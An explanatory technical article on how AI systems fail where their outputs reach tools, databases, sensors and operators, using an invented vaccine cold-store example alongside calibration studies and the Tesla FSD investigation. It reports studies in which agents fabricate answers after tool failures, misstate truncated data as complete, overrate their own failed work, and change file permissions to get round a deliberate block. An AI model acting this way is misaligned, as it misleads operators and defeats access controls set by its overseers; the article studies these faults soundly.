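# Where AI outputs reach operational systems: how tool calls, database writes and operator interfaces fail

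## What an integration point is and how one fails

An integration point is a place where data or control passes between an AI system and another system or a person. An AI system affects the world only where something or someone else uses its output. For example, a program may run a language model's text as a command, a rule may fire because a classifier's score is above a threshold, a database may store a model's conclusion, or a person may press "approve" because of a recommendation on a screen. Integration points also exist on the input side, where sensors, files and data feeds supply all the information the model receives.

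The term is older than the current generation of AI. In *Failure Comes in Flavors*, a set of slides for software engineers, Nygard (2012) ranked integrations as the first risk to a system's stability, arguing that any connection between two programs will eventually hang or break.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from the public records of 40 open-source AI projects and traced them to root causes. The most common cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the data the next one required. Changes in outside software libraries came second, at 21.9%. The researchers conclude that failures often originate at the boundaries between components, but they define those boundaries broadly. Only 11 of the 385 faults were in tool calling itself, and many others were failed installations. Because the sample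 comes from public bug reports, it also excludes faults that nobody noticed.

### One batch, from sensor to screen

An invented example shows where the boundaries are. A pharmaceutical cold store keeps vaccines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. An AI system reads the temperature sensors, quarantines any batch it judges to have spoiled, and prepares a replacement order for an operator to approve. At 2 a.m. one day, the refrigeration in one bay weakens and batch B-1047 starts to warm.

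A sensor on the shelf sends one reading a minute across the first boundary. Each reading consists of a number (9.4 by four o'clock), a time and a sensor code. A data service stores the readings and passes the last six hours of them, 360 in all, to a language model, which is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. These readings are the model's only information about the shelf.

The model classifies the batch as spoiled, with a confidence score of 0.93. A rule allows the system to quarantine a batch without human review if the score is 0.90 or above. Below that, a pharmacist reviews the case first. The rule checks only the score, so it would fire even if the model had produced 0.93 for a bad reason.

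Next the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is `quarantine_batch`, and the arguments are the batch number and a reason, "above 8 °C for 95 minutes". The model cannot run the function itself. The harness, which is the software around the model, parses the model's output, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the harness as a loop that also decides when to stop, and defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act.

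The harness passes the request to the warehouse database, which changes the status of B-1047 from "available" to "quarantined". The people who load the delivery vans in the morning rely on that status and never look at the temperatures.

The operator's screen comes last and shows the judgement, a temperature graph and a proposed order for 400 replacement doses. The operator sits in an office, and everything she knows about the batch comes from the screen. When she presses "approve", control passes back to the software, and the purchasing system treats her click as authorisation to spend money.

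Some information is lost at every integration point. The loaders cannot tell a quarantine at 0.93 from one at 0.99, and the purchasing system has no record of whether the operator looked at the graph. Each receiver acts only on the information it receives, so a mistake early in the chain can look normal at the end.

### What a caller may rely on

Many AI agents discover and call external tools through an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the MCP specification, *Tools* (2026), a server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a schema and usually a plain-language description. A schema formally defines the fields and types that a tool call or record must have. The schema for `quarantine_batch` would require a text field, `batch_id`, and software could reject any call without that field.

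A schema does not enforce everything a caller needs. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool's output must include a `temperature` field of type "number", but the unit, Celsius, appears only in the field's description. A server that returned 72.5 in Fahrenheit would pass the type check. This error is plausible, since another example weather tool on the same page gives the temperature in Fahrenheit.

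An interface contract is everything a caller may rely on at a boundary, including the schema, the units, the timing, the errors, and whether it is safe to repeat a call. In the cold store, the contract might specify that temperatures are in Celsius, that the newest reading is at most two minutes old, and that a request about an unknown batch returns an error instead of an empty list. It should also state that repeating a quarantine request for the same batch is harmless, but repeating an order buys another 400 doses. Software can check the schema on every call, but the other terms often exist only in documentation or in the memory of whoever built the service.

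### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for what goes wrong at such boundaries predates language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that everyday speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

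Suppose a technician replaces the shelf sensor and leaves the new one set to Fahrenheit. That setting is the fault. It is dormant until the sensor takes its first reading and the data service stores 41 in a column of Celsius values. The stored 41 is an error, because the shelf is at a normal 5 °C. The data service fails when it delivers the 41 to the model. If no one ever requests that reading, no failure occurs.

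This failure is an external fault for the AI system, and the sequence starts again. The model's judgement that the batch has spoiled is an error inside the AI system. The AI system fails when it quarantines the sound batch, and that failure is in turn an external fault for the warehouse. Avižienis and colleagues call this the chain of threats. Because of it, somebody may notice a problem several boundaries away from the place that needs repair.

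They judge failure by what a system is for, not by its written specification. The data service's documentation might allow at most 100 readings per request when a caller needs 360. If the service returns 100, it has followed its documentation but still failed the caller, and the fault is in the specification.

Failures can also be divided into content failures and timing failures. In a content failure, the information that arrives is wrong, such as a reading of 5.0 °C from a shelf at 9.4 °C. A timing failure occurs when information arrives too early, too late or never, as when a correct reading of 9.4 °C arrives after the vans have left. Users of the same service may also see different information. For example, the database may list the batch as quarantined while the operator's screen still shows an old copy of the record that reads "available".

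*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to tool calls and also classifies failures by how long they last. A permanent failure, such as an expired password, recurs on every call until somebody corrects the cause. A transient failure, such as a database restart, soon clears without intervention. An intermittent failure comes and goes in bursts, as when a loose sensor cable might lose contact whenever the compressor vibrates. Repeating the call is sensible after a transient failure but useless after a permanent one. After an intermittent failure, a repeat can mislead because one good answer looks like a recovery when the fault may still be there.

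### Explicit errors and silent failures

Suppose the model swaps two digits and requests a quarantine for B-1074, a batch that does not exist. The warehouse system rejects the call and returns a message saying it has no such batch. This is an explicit error, meaning that the receiving side reports the failure. The spoiled batch is still available for loading, but the error message appears in both the log and the model's next input, so a person or a program can act on it.

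A silent failure produces a result in the expected format with no error signal. In the cold store, the harness requests six hours of readings, but the data service is limited to 100 and returns only those from 22:00 to 23:40, with a success status. The refrigeration weakened at 02:00, so the returned readings don't show it. All 100 are between 2 and 8 °C, so the model classifies the batch as sound, and the vans leave with it.

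*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, describes nearly the same case, in which an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports on "the records". The limit does little harm while the data stays in a tool whose user knows about it, but it leads to a false statement once an agent presents those records as the whole collection.

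*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) defines *V<sub>q</sub>(z)* as 1 if the returned content *z* holds valid and usable data for the query *q*, and 0 if it does not. A failure is signalled when the response reports that the call did not succeed, and unsignalled when the status looks like success although *V<sub>q</sub>(z)* = 0. Unsignalled failures are hard to catch because nobody can tell from the data alone whether it is valid for the query. The same 100 readings can validly answer how warm the shelf was at 23:00 but not whether it passed 8 °C during the night.

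*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) measured how readily real services fail in this way by sending plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong name for a search filter, to 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data from one another). Eleven of the 15 answered at least one mistake with a success status and the wrong content. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered collection, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. The researchers provoked these failures on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often they happen in daily use. Explicit errors dominate the failure reports that Iannillo and colleagues mined from public MCP projects, but people are also least likely to notice and report silent failures.

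The names for this distinction vary. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the terms in its title. Avižienis and colleagues call the two kinds signaled and unsignaled failures, and confusingly reserve "silent failure" for a service that delivers nothing at all. In *Stability Patterns ... and Antipatterns*, Nygard (2012) drew an older, similar but not identical distinction between "in spec" failures, such as a refused connection, and "out of spec" ones, such as a server that accepts the connection and then sends no data. A program can detect the missing data with a timeout, but the truncated temperature record gives it no comparable sign of failure.

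### When the caller is a language model

Conventional software handles a failure as its programmers specified. It repeats the call, follows a branch written for that error code, or stops. An agent's response depends on what the model writes next, which varies from run to run. Kraishan ran six models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. Even without a fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, ranging from 41.7% for the least consistent models to 84.4% for the most consistent one. Kraishan ran the models with a fairly high setting for randomness in word choice, and a lower one would probably have raised the agreement. Even so, an agent that handled an unknown batch number correctly in one test may handle it differently the next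 night.

Error messages also work differently, because the model receives them as text. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers who build MCP servers, a tool that fails returns an ordinary result with an `isError` flag and a message in words. In the guide's example, the model requests a note called "drafts". The tool replies that no such note exists and lists the one that does, "welcome", and the model retries with that name. The protocol's designers intended this behaviour, and their proposal, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, sent errors about bad arguments to the model so that it could correct itself without human help.

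The retry in that example succeeds, but it fetches a different note from the one requested. In the cold store, a message that there is no batch B-1074 might lead the model to check the number and find its mistake. If the message also listed the existing batches, the model might pick B-1075 and quarantine the wrong batch. A conventional program would ignore the wording of an error message and branch on the error code, but a language model can act on the wording, which makes it part of the interface contract.

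Agents also sometimes continue after errors that would normally halt a conventional program, such as being unable to open a file. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents, again not built on the strongest models, on tasks with real files and databases, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. In the runs where the operating system denied permission to read a file, the agents reported that they could not get the data or gave no result 78.1% of the time, but gave a wrong or unsupported answer 15.3% of the time.

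In a further test, the researchers allowed the agents to change the file permissions. The agent built on DeepSeek-V4 reached the right answer in 81.9% of these runs, up from 9.7% while the block was in place. That is a success on a benchmark, but a quality inspector may have locked a cold-store record deliberately, and an agent that treats the lock as a technical obstacle defeats the lock's purpose.

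Agents and ordinary code differ less when a failure is silent. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the true figure was 48,750. A simple script would have added up the same rows and printed the same wrong number, but without the claim that it covered all rows.

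## Sensor and data inputs

Suppose the sensor beside batch B-1047 sticks at 5.0 °C at midnight, two hours before the refrigeration weakens. At 4 a.m. the model receives two hours of ordinary readings followed by four hours of 5.0 °C, and classifies the batch as sound with a confidence score of 0.98. That score would be appropriate if the shelf had really stayed at 5.0 °C, but the model calculates it from the readings without accounting for whether the sensor works. Good calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the model is right, does not help if engineers checked it only on data from working sensors.

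Programs that detect objects in data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. *TRIM* (2026) points out that when these programs miss an object, they may produce no candidate detection at all, so a rule that checks confidence scores has no score to check.

### How readings go wrong

A sensor can fail while it stays connected, synchronised and calibrated, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes of cameras and lidar. The cold store could suffer any of these seven faults:

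| Fault | Cause in the cold store | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The sensor's electronics lock up | 5.0 °C every minute while the shelf warms to 9.4 |
| Slow drift | An ageing sensor reads 0.1 °C lower each week | After 26 weeks, 6.8 °C from a shelf at 9.4 |
| Dropout | The radio link fails from 02:10 to 03:50 | A record with 100 minutes missing |
| Delay | A network queue holds readings for three hours | At 04:00, nothing newer than 01:00 |
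| Noise | The compressor causes electrical interference | Readings that jump between 3 and 12 °C on a steady shelf |
| Changed unit | A replacement sensor reports Fahrenheit | 41 from a shelf at 5 °C |
| Stale record from a cache | The data service returns a copy it saved yesterday to answer faster | A complete and accurate record of the wrong night |

A later check can find a dropout if the data service leaves the gap empty. If the service instead repeats the last good reading, the dropout becomes a stuck value and the failure is silent.

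### Checks before the model runs

Ordinary software can catch many of these faults before the model runs. It makes sense to start with checks that need only one reading, because comparing two sensors is pointless until both readings are recent and in the same unit.

A range check rejects values that the shelf could not physically reach. Limits of −10 and 30 °C would reject the 41 from the Fahrenheit sensor. Narrowing the limits to 2 and 8 °C would be a mistake because it would discard evidence of spoilage.

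The next check is the rate of change. A shelf full of vaccines cannot go from 5 to 12 °C and back in two minutes, so jumps of that size indicate noise. Too little change can also reveal a fault: if readings normally vary by a tenth of a degree as the compressor cycles, 240 identical ones in a row suggest a stuck sensor.

A freshness check compares the newest timestamp with the clock. With a limit of two minutes, it catches the delayed readings and yesterday's cached copy if the timestamp records when the sensor took the measurement. If the data service instead stamps each record on delivery, yesterday's readings look new. The check also misses the dropout because readings resumed at 03:50, so the software has to count the readings as well.

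Slow drift passes all of these checks because every reading is plausible, recent and close to the one before. Detecting it requires a second source, such as another sensor on the same shelf. When the two differ by 2.6 °C, at least one is wrong, but the software can't determine which, so the safe response is to pass the case to the pharmacist.

### Voting and shared causes

With a third sensor, the software can accept a temperature only if at least two of the three sensors agree on it. Suppose each sensor is wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that exactly two sensors are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.01³ = 0.000001. The probability that a majority is wrong is therefore 0.000298, about one thirty-fourth of a single sensor's error rate. The probability of accepting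 a wrong temperature should be lower still, because two faulty sensors would also have to agree with each other. If no two sensors agree, the software can report an error.

This arithmetic assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose all three share a power supply whose voltage sags with probability 0.001, making each sensor read 4 °C low. On a shelf at 9.4 °C, they would all read 5.4 °C, and the vote would be unanimous. The probability of a wrong majority rises to about 0.0013, more than four times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the power supply. Adding two more sensors on the same supply would cut the contribution from independent failures to about 0.00001 but leave the supply's contribution at 0.001.

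Separate power supplies would remove that cause but not others. A technician may have calibrated all three sensors against the same faulty thermometer. If the readings all pass through one data service, a stale cache can return three old records that agree.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An engineer can write down limits for a temperature but not for a whole camera image, because every pixel may be within its permitted range while the image is useless.

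A learned model does not reliably warn of bad input. Training fits its outputs to the training examples but does little to constrain them for inputs unlike those examples. A classifier with only two labels, "sound" and "spoiled", divides its confidence between them whatever it receives, even a night of Fahrenheit readings. An input far from every training example can still produce a score near 1.

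An out-of-distribution detector is a separate test that estimates how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Some detectors compare readings from several sensors, or successive readings from one sensor. Others compare the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, with those it computes on normal data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field, lists blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and a mismatch between Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of unfamiliar input. It classifies these as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the probability of each label given the input, *p(y|x)*, stays constant. A model trained on daytime images and used at night fits that definition.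 The unit mismatch fits it less well, because a reading of 41 from a chilled shelf is a fault in Celsius but normal in Fahrenheit, so the correct label for the same input changes too.

A more basic limit of out-of-distribution detectors is that they flag unfamiliar data, so they can miss false readings that look normal. The stuck sensor's 5.0 °C is about as familiar as any input in the cold store. A detector that examines single readings would miss the fault, but one that examines the whole night might notice that the reading never changed.

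Detectors also have trouble with mild faults. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested one on street images with artificial fog, white patches and random noise. Detection improved as the corruption became more severe, but it was poor in light fog, where the images closely resemble normal ones. Light fog also did less harm to the driving model's performance, so those misses matter less.

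Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of the mild cases but also raise more false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this trade-off for a vision-based landing system whose image model made errors on roughly 20% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor could reject images that the model would have handled correctly, which was a significant drawback under fog and random noise. A second type of monitor, tied more closely to the model's internal workings, was less effective at catching the corrupted images that caused errors. The study suggests running the out-of-distribution monitor first, then using the second type for finer decisions on the remaining images.

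Most of this evidence comes from artificial faults. For lidar, the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) reports that varied real-world test data is scarce and that researchers often ignore how fast a detector runs. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tested a driving system on camera and lidar faults more severe than those in its training, but notes that such tests do not show that a detector works on real roads.

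### Black and frozen cameras

Robot experiments have measured how bad inputs affect vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), modest changes to conditions such as the camera's viewpoint cut the models' success rate from 95% to below 30%.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), Suh, Han and colleagues compared a missing image with an outdated one. They ran two models, π0.5 and GR00T, on a simulated robot arm with one camera facing the scene and another on the wrist. In each faulty run, they either replaced one camera's image with a black frame (a dropout) or repeated its last frame from before the fault (a stuck value). Each condition had 450 runs.

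Frozen camera images reduced task success more than black ones. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 still completed 28.9% of its tasks and GR00T 51.6%, but when it was frozen, the rates were between 5.8% and 9.3%. For the wrist camera, success rates were 13.1% and 12.2% with a black image and 3.6% or less with a frozen one.

A frozen image is also harder to notice at first than a black one, which could change the robot's movement immediately. For about one second after the wrist camera froze, the robot's movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze, their direction was almost unrelated to the correct one.

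Success rates don't measure all the harm a failed camera can cause. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of runs with a black wrist-camera image and in none with a frozen one. The robot disturbed other objects in 5.3% of runs with the black image and 42.7% with the frozen one. Sustained contact forces exceeded 100 newtons in 36.0% of runs with the frozen image and in none with the black one. When the wrist camera failed after the robot had gripped an object, black images caused slightly more drops than frozen ones, a difference of three or four runs in 150.

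The robot also measured the positions of its own arm and gripper. Comparing these with the camera image could reveal a frozen camera, because the image would stay still while the arm moved. Without such a check, a second source of information is of limited use. Position data raised π0.5's success with a frozen scene camera only from 1.3% to 2.7%, compared with a rise from 12.7% to 23.3% when that camera was black.

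Suh and colleagues also tried replacing the model's internal representation of the faulty image with an average computed from normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which the robot disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the black image had suppressed movement, whereas the model may have treated the average as a valid view and acted on it.

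Ten trials per condition on a real robot showed a similar pattern. π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when it was frozen, and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with the black image, the robot touched something it should not have.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver-assistance software that plans a car's path from camera images while a human driver supervises. Tesla began removing radar from the design in mid-2021 and added a degradation detection system. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is investigating whether that system detects when conditions such as glare, fog or airborne dust have impaired the cameras and warns the driver in time to respond.

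NHTSA opened the investigation on October 17, 2024 over four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered 2,410,002 vehicles. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for seeking a recall (TTNews, 2026). By then the case covered nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

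NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the detection system in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detection system and the updated version.

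Tesla began developing that update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA also cites Tesla's public statement in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Daily Journal's *US to probe Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed* reports Tesla's general position that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times.

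Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publishing the marked parts of its first response would help competitors. A later response is confidential in full, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders also cannot calculate the detection system's failure rate from nine crashes, because the public documents do not include how often it worked. The count may be too low, since Tesla described data gaps that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

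In its letter of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the regulator notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It requests the missing figures: the alarm thresholds, the counts of correct and false detections, and the time between the first appearance of an obstruction and the alert. It asks how Tesla reduced false alarms about visibility and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

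Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23, including those on alerts and false alarms. By early December 2026, no recall or closure of the case had become public.

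## Confidence scores that trigger actions

A threshold converts a score into an action. In the cold store, a score of 0.93 quarantines batch B-1047 immediately, while a score of 0.89 would have sent the case to the pharmacist. Other rules discard outputs that score below a threshold. For example, if a filter hides warnings that score under 0.30, the operator doesn't know the model raised them. All these rules depend on a given score meaning the same thing every night.

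### When a score is a probability

Suppose the model reports the probability *c* that a batch has spoiled, so that a verdict of "sound" with a confidence of 0.98 becomes *c* = 0.02. Let *Y* be 1 if the batch has spoiled and 0 if it has not. The model is calibrated if Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that it states. Of the batches with a stated probability of 0.02, for example, 2% should be spoiled. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), uses this definition of calibration.

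The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts *n* predictions into bins of similar confidence. It then averages the gap between the stated probability *c̄<sub>m</sub>* and the actual rate *ȳ<sub>m</sub>* in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions *n<sub>m</sub>* in it:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (*n<sub>m</sub>* / *n*) · |*ȳ<sub>m</sub>* − *c̄<sub>m</sub>*|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome:

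Brier = (1/*n*) · Σ<sub>i</sub> (*c<sub>i</sub>* − *Y<sub>i</sub>*)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a laboratory tested 1,000 batches after temperature alarms, with these results:

| Stated probability | Batches | Spoiled | Actual rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.064 | 77.12 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 25.00 |
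| 0.93 | 100 | 83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 15.11 |
| All | 1,000 | 213 | 0.213 | | 0.074 | 117.23 |

The ECE is 0.074 and the Brier score is 117.23/1,000, or about 0.117. A model that output 0.213 for every batch would have an ECE of zero, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.168, and nobody could use it to find the spoiled batches. The ECE also depends on how the scores are binned, and Lin and colleagues note that this can change which method looks better.

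A third measure, the AUROC, assesses only how well the scores rank the batches. It is the probability that a randomly chosen spoiled batch has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.78. Halving all its scores would leave that value unchanged but make the scores poor probability estimates.

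### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a rule must either discard a batch or release it. Discarding a good batch costs $5,000, releasing a spoiled one costs $100,000, and correct decisions cost nothing extra. If *p* is the probability of spoilage, discarding has an expected cost of 5,000(1 − *p*) and releasing one of 100,000*p*. Discarding is cheaper when

100,000*p* > 5,000(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 5,000/105,000 ≈ 0.048.

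If the model scores a batch at 0.02, that score implies an expected cost of $2,000 for releasing the batch and $4,900 for discarding it, so the rule releases it. If the true rate for such batches is 0.10, the expected costs are $10,000 and $4,500. Releasing then costs $5,500 more per batch on average than discarding, or $4.4 million over the 800 batches in the table's first row.

The 0.93 row has a wider gap but costs nothing, because 0.93 and 0.83 are both far above the threshold. Calibration error costs money only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold, and the ECE doesn't account for where the threshold is.

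The same reasoning applies to whether a model should answer a question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). The cold store's costs correspond to λ = 20, so it should release a batch only if the batch is at least 95.2% likely to be sound.

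The prompt stated the penalty, but the models almost never abstained, even when it reached 100 points. An explicit instruction to base the decision on their confidence changed little. When the researchers applied the formula to the models' stated confidence outside the model, results improved for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. This is a good reason to put a threshold in the harness rather than in the prompt. However, the models' stated confidence was much too high, so at penalties of 10 or more all ten still averaged below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time.

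### How a score loses its meaning

A change in the base rate, the share of all batches that spoil, can make an accurate score of 0.02 inaccurate. Suppose an ageing compressor raises that share from 1% to 5%, while spoiled and sound batches each produce the same kinds of readings as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of spoilage at every score grow by a factor of (0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.01/0.99) ≈ 5.2. A batch that the model still scores at 0.02 now has a spoilage probability of about 0.096, about twice the threshold.

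Hospitals use similar scores to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, between three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients may have been sicker, so the counts do not show how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

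Health systems using the same model can need different thresholds. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37, although each had tuned the model on its own patients. Sepsis rates explain little of this difference, since sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the Michigan visits and 3.5% of the Emory visits.

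The sepsis scores also show why a ranking score shouldn't be read as a probability. The ranking was good, with an AUROC of 0.90, but only 25% of the Emory visits that reached a score of 37 out of 100 involved sepsis. Reading that score as a 37% risk would overstate the danger. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models used to decide when an assistant should offer a hint, and the model that ranked best was the worst calibrated.

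A new model version can change every score while the rule stays the same. In that comparison of six models, the threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold. OpenAI deliberately changed what its moderation scores meant. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the new model's scores were calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category. A customer who had tuned a threshold to the old scores would have to tune it again.

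Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how updating a language model changes the scores it gives research proposals. They replaced three models with their successors and compared which proposals came in the top 30%. Between 37% and 59% of the selection changed. The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was the worst case, because the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific and sensible justification for each, so a person who read a sample of them would not have noticed the problem.

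Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each fault. If all scores have moved in one direction, a formula can convert them. If their order has changed, the pipeline has to score the old cases again. If the scores no longer distinguish between cases, nobody should deploy the new version. They estimate that a team can tell these faults apart with about 200 test calls on known cases.

Another remedy is to give each score a fixed meaning and recalibrate each release to match. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) assigns a score of 0.5 to a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 harmless cases, and 0.7 to one in 10,000. On credit-card data, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets, for targets down to one in 1,000. This keeps the alarm load steady, but the cost formula cannot use a false-alarm rate directly because it is not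 a probability of spoilage. The method also requires about 64,000 harmless cases to estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within a quarter of its value.

Uncertainty can also get lost between two stages. Suppose one program identifies the batch that was on the warm shelf and is right with probability 0.90, but passes on only the batch number. The model then judges that batch spoiled with 0.95 confidence. The quarantine rule receives 0.95 and acts without review. If the two errors are independent, the probability that both steps are right is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, low enough that the case should have gone to the pharmacist.

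Passing on both numbers helps, but multiplying them is correct only if the errors are independent. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so 0.5 is a calibrated confidence for each step, and the product is 0.25. But the true probability that both succeed is 0.5 if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. The example assumes that no later step can repair a failed one, so it does not cover agents that retry.

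### What language models' confidence is worth

A confidence score for a language model's answer can come from three sources. Token probabilities are the numbers the model computes for each word or word fragment as it writes. Stated confidence is a figure the model writes when a prompt asks for one. Agreement is how often several runs of the same task end in the same answer. Earlier studies disagree about which is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether token probabilities or stated confidence performs better can depend on how the two are compared, even for identical answers.

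*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three confidence measures for agents on long research tasks, using five models. The confidence the agent stated at the end had an average AUROC of 0.85 and usually beat token probabilities. Agreement across eight runs, tested on two of the models, came close to stated confidence but beat it only on Humanity's Last Exam. Measuring agreement also takes eight times as much compute, and in a live purchasing system it could lead to the same order being placed eight times.

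A threshold on these figures would still fail. The agents were 65% confident on average when they finished but succeeded only 31% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.34. Halfway through a task, their average confidence was 77%, and no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which makes confidence in the first irrelevant. On command-line tasks, where early actions leave lasting changes, the halfway AUROC was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78.

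Confidence after a failed task is the most important case for a rule that accepts finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three coding agents on 100 software tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model review each result:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
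| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These reviews gave failed work a 0.7 or higher chance of success 72% of the time. They barely separated good work from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Li and colleagues' command-line agents did much better, with AUROCs of 0.79 or more at the end of a task. This may be because those agents had seen the output of their own commands, while Kaddour's reviewers could read the code but not run it. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures are dated.

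Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the share of confident estimates on failed tasks from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this prompt lowered all estimates by about the same amount, whether the work was good or bad. Fitting a curve from its scores under the original prompt to actual outcomes cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. But a fitted curve cannot improve how the scores rank good work against bad, so the result was close to that of a model that outputs 0.213 for every batch.

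Agreement between different models was no safer to act on. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

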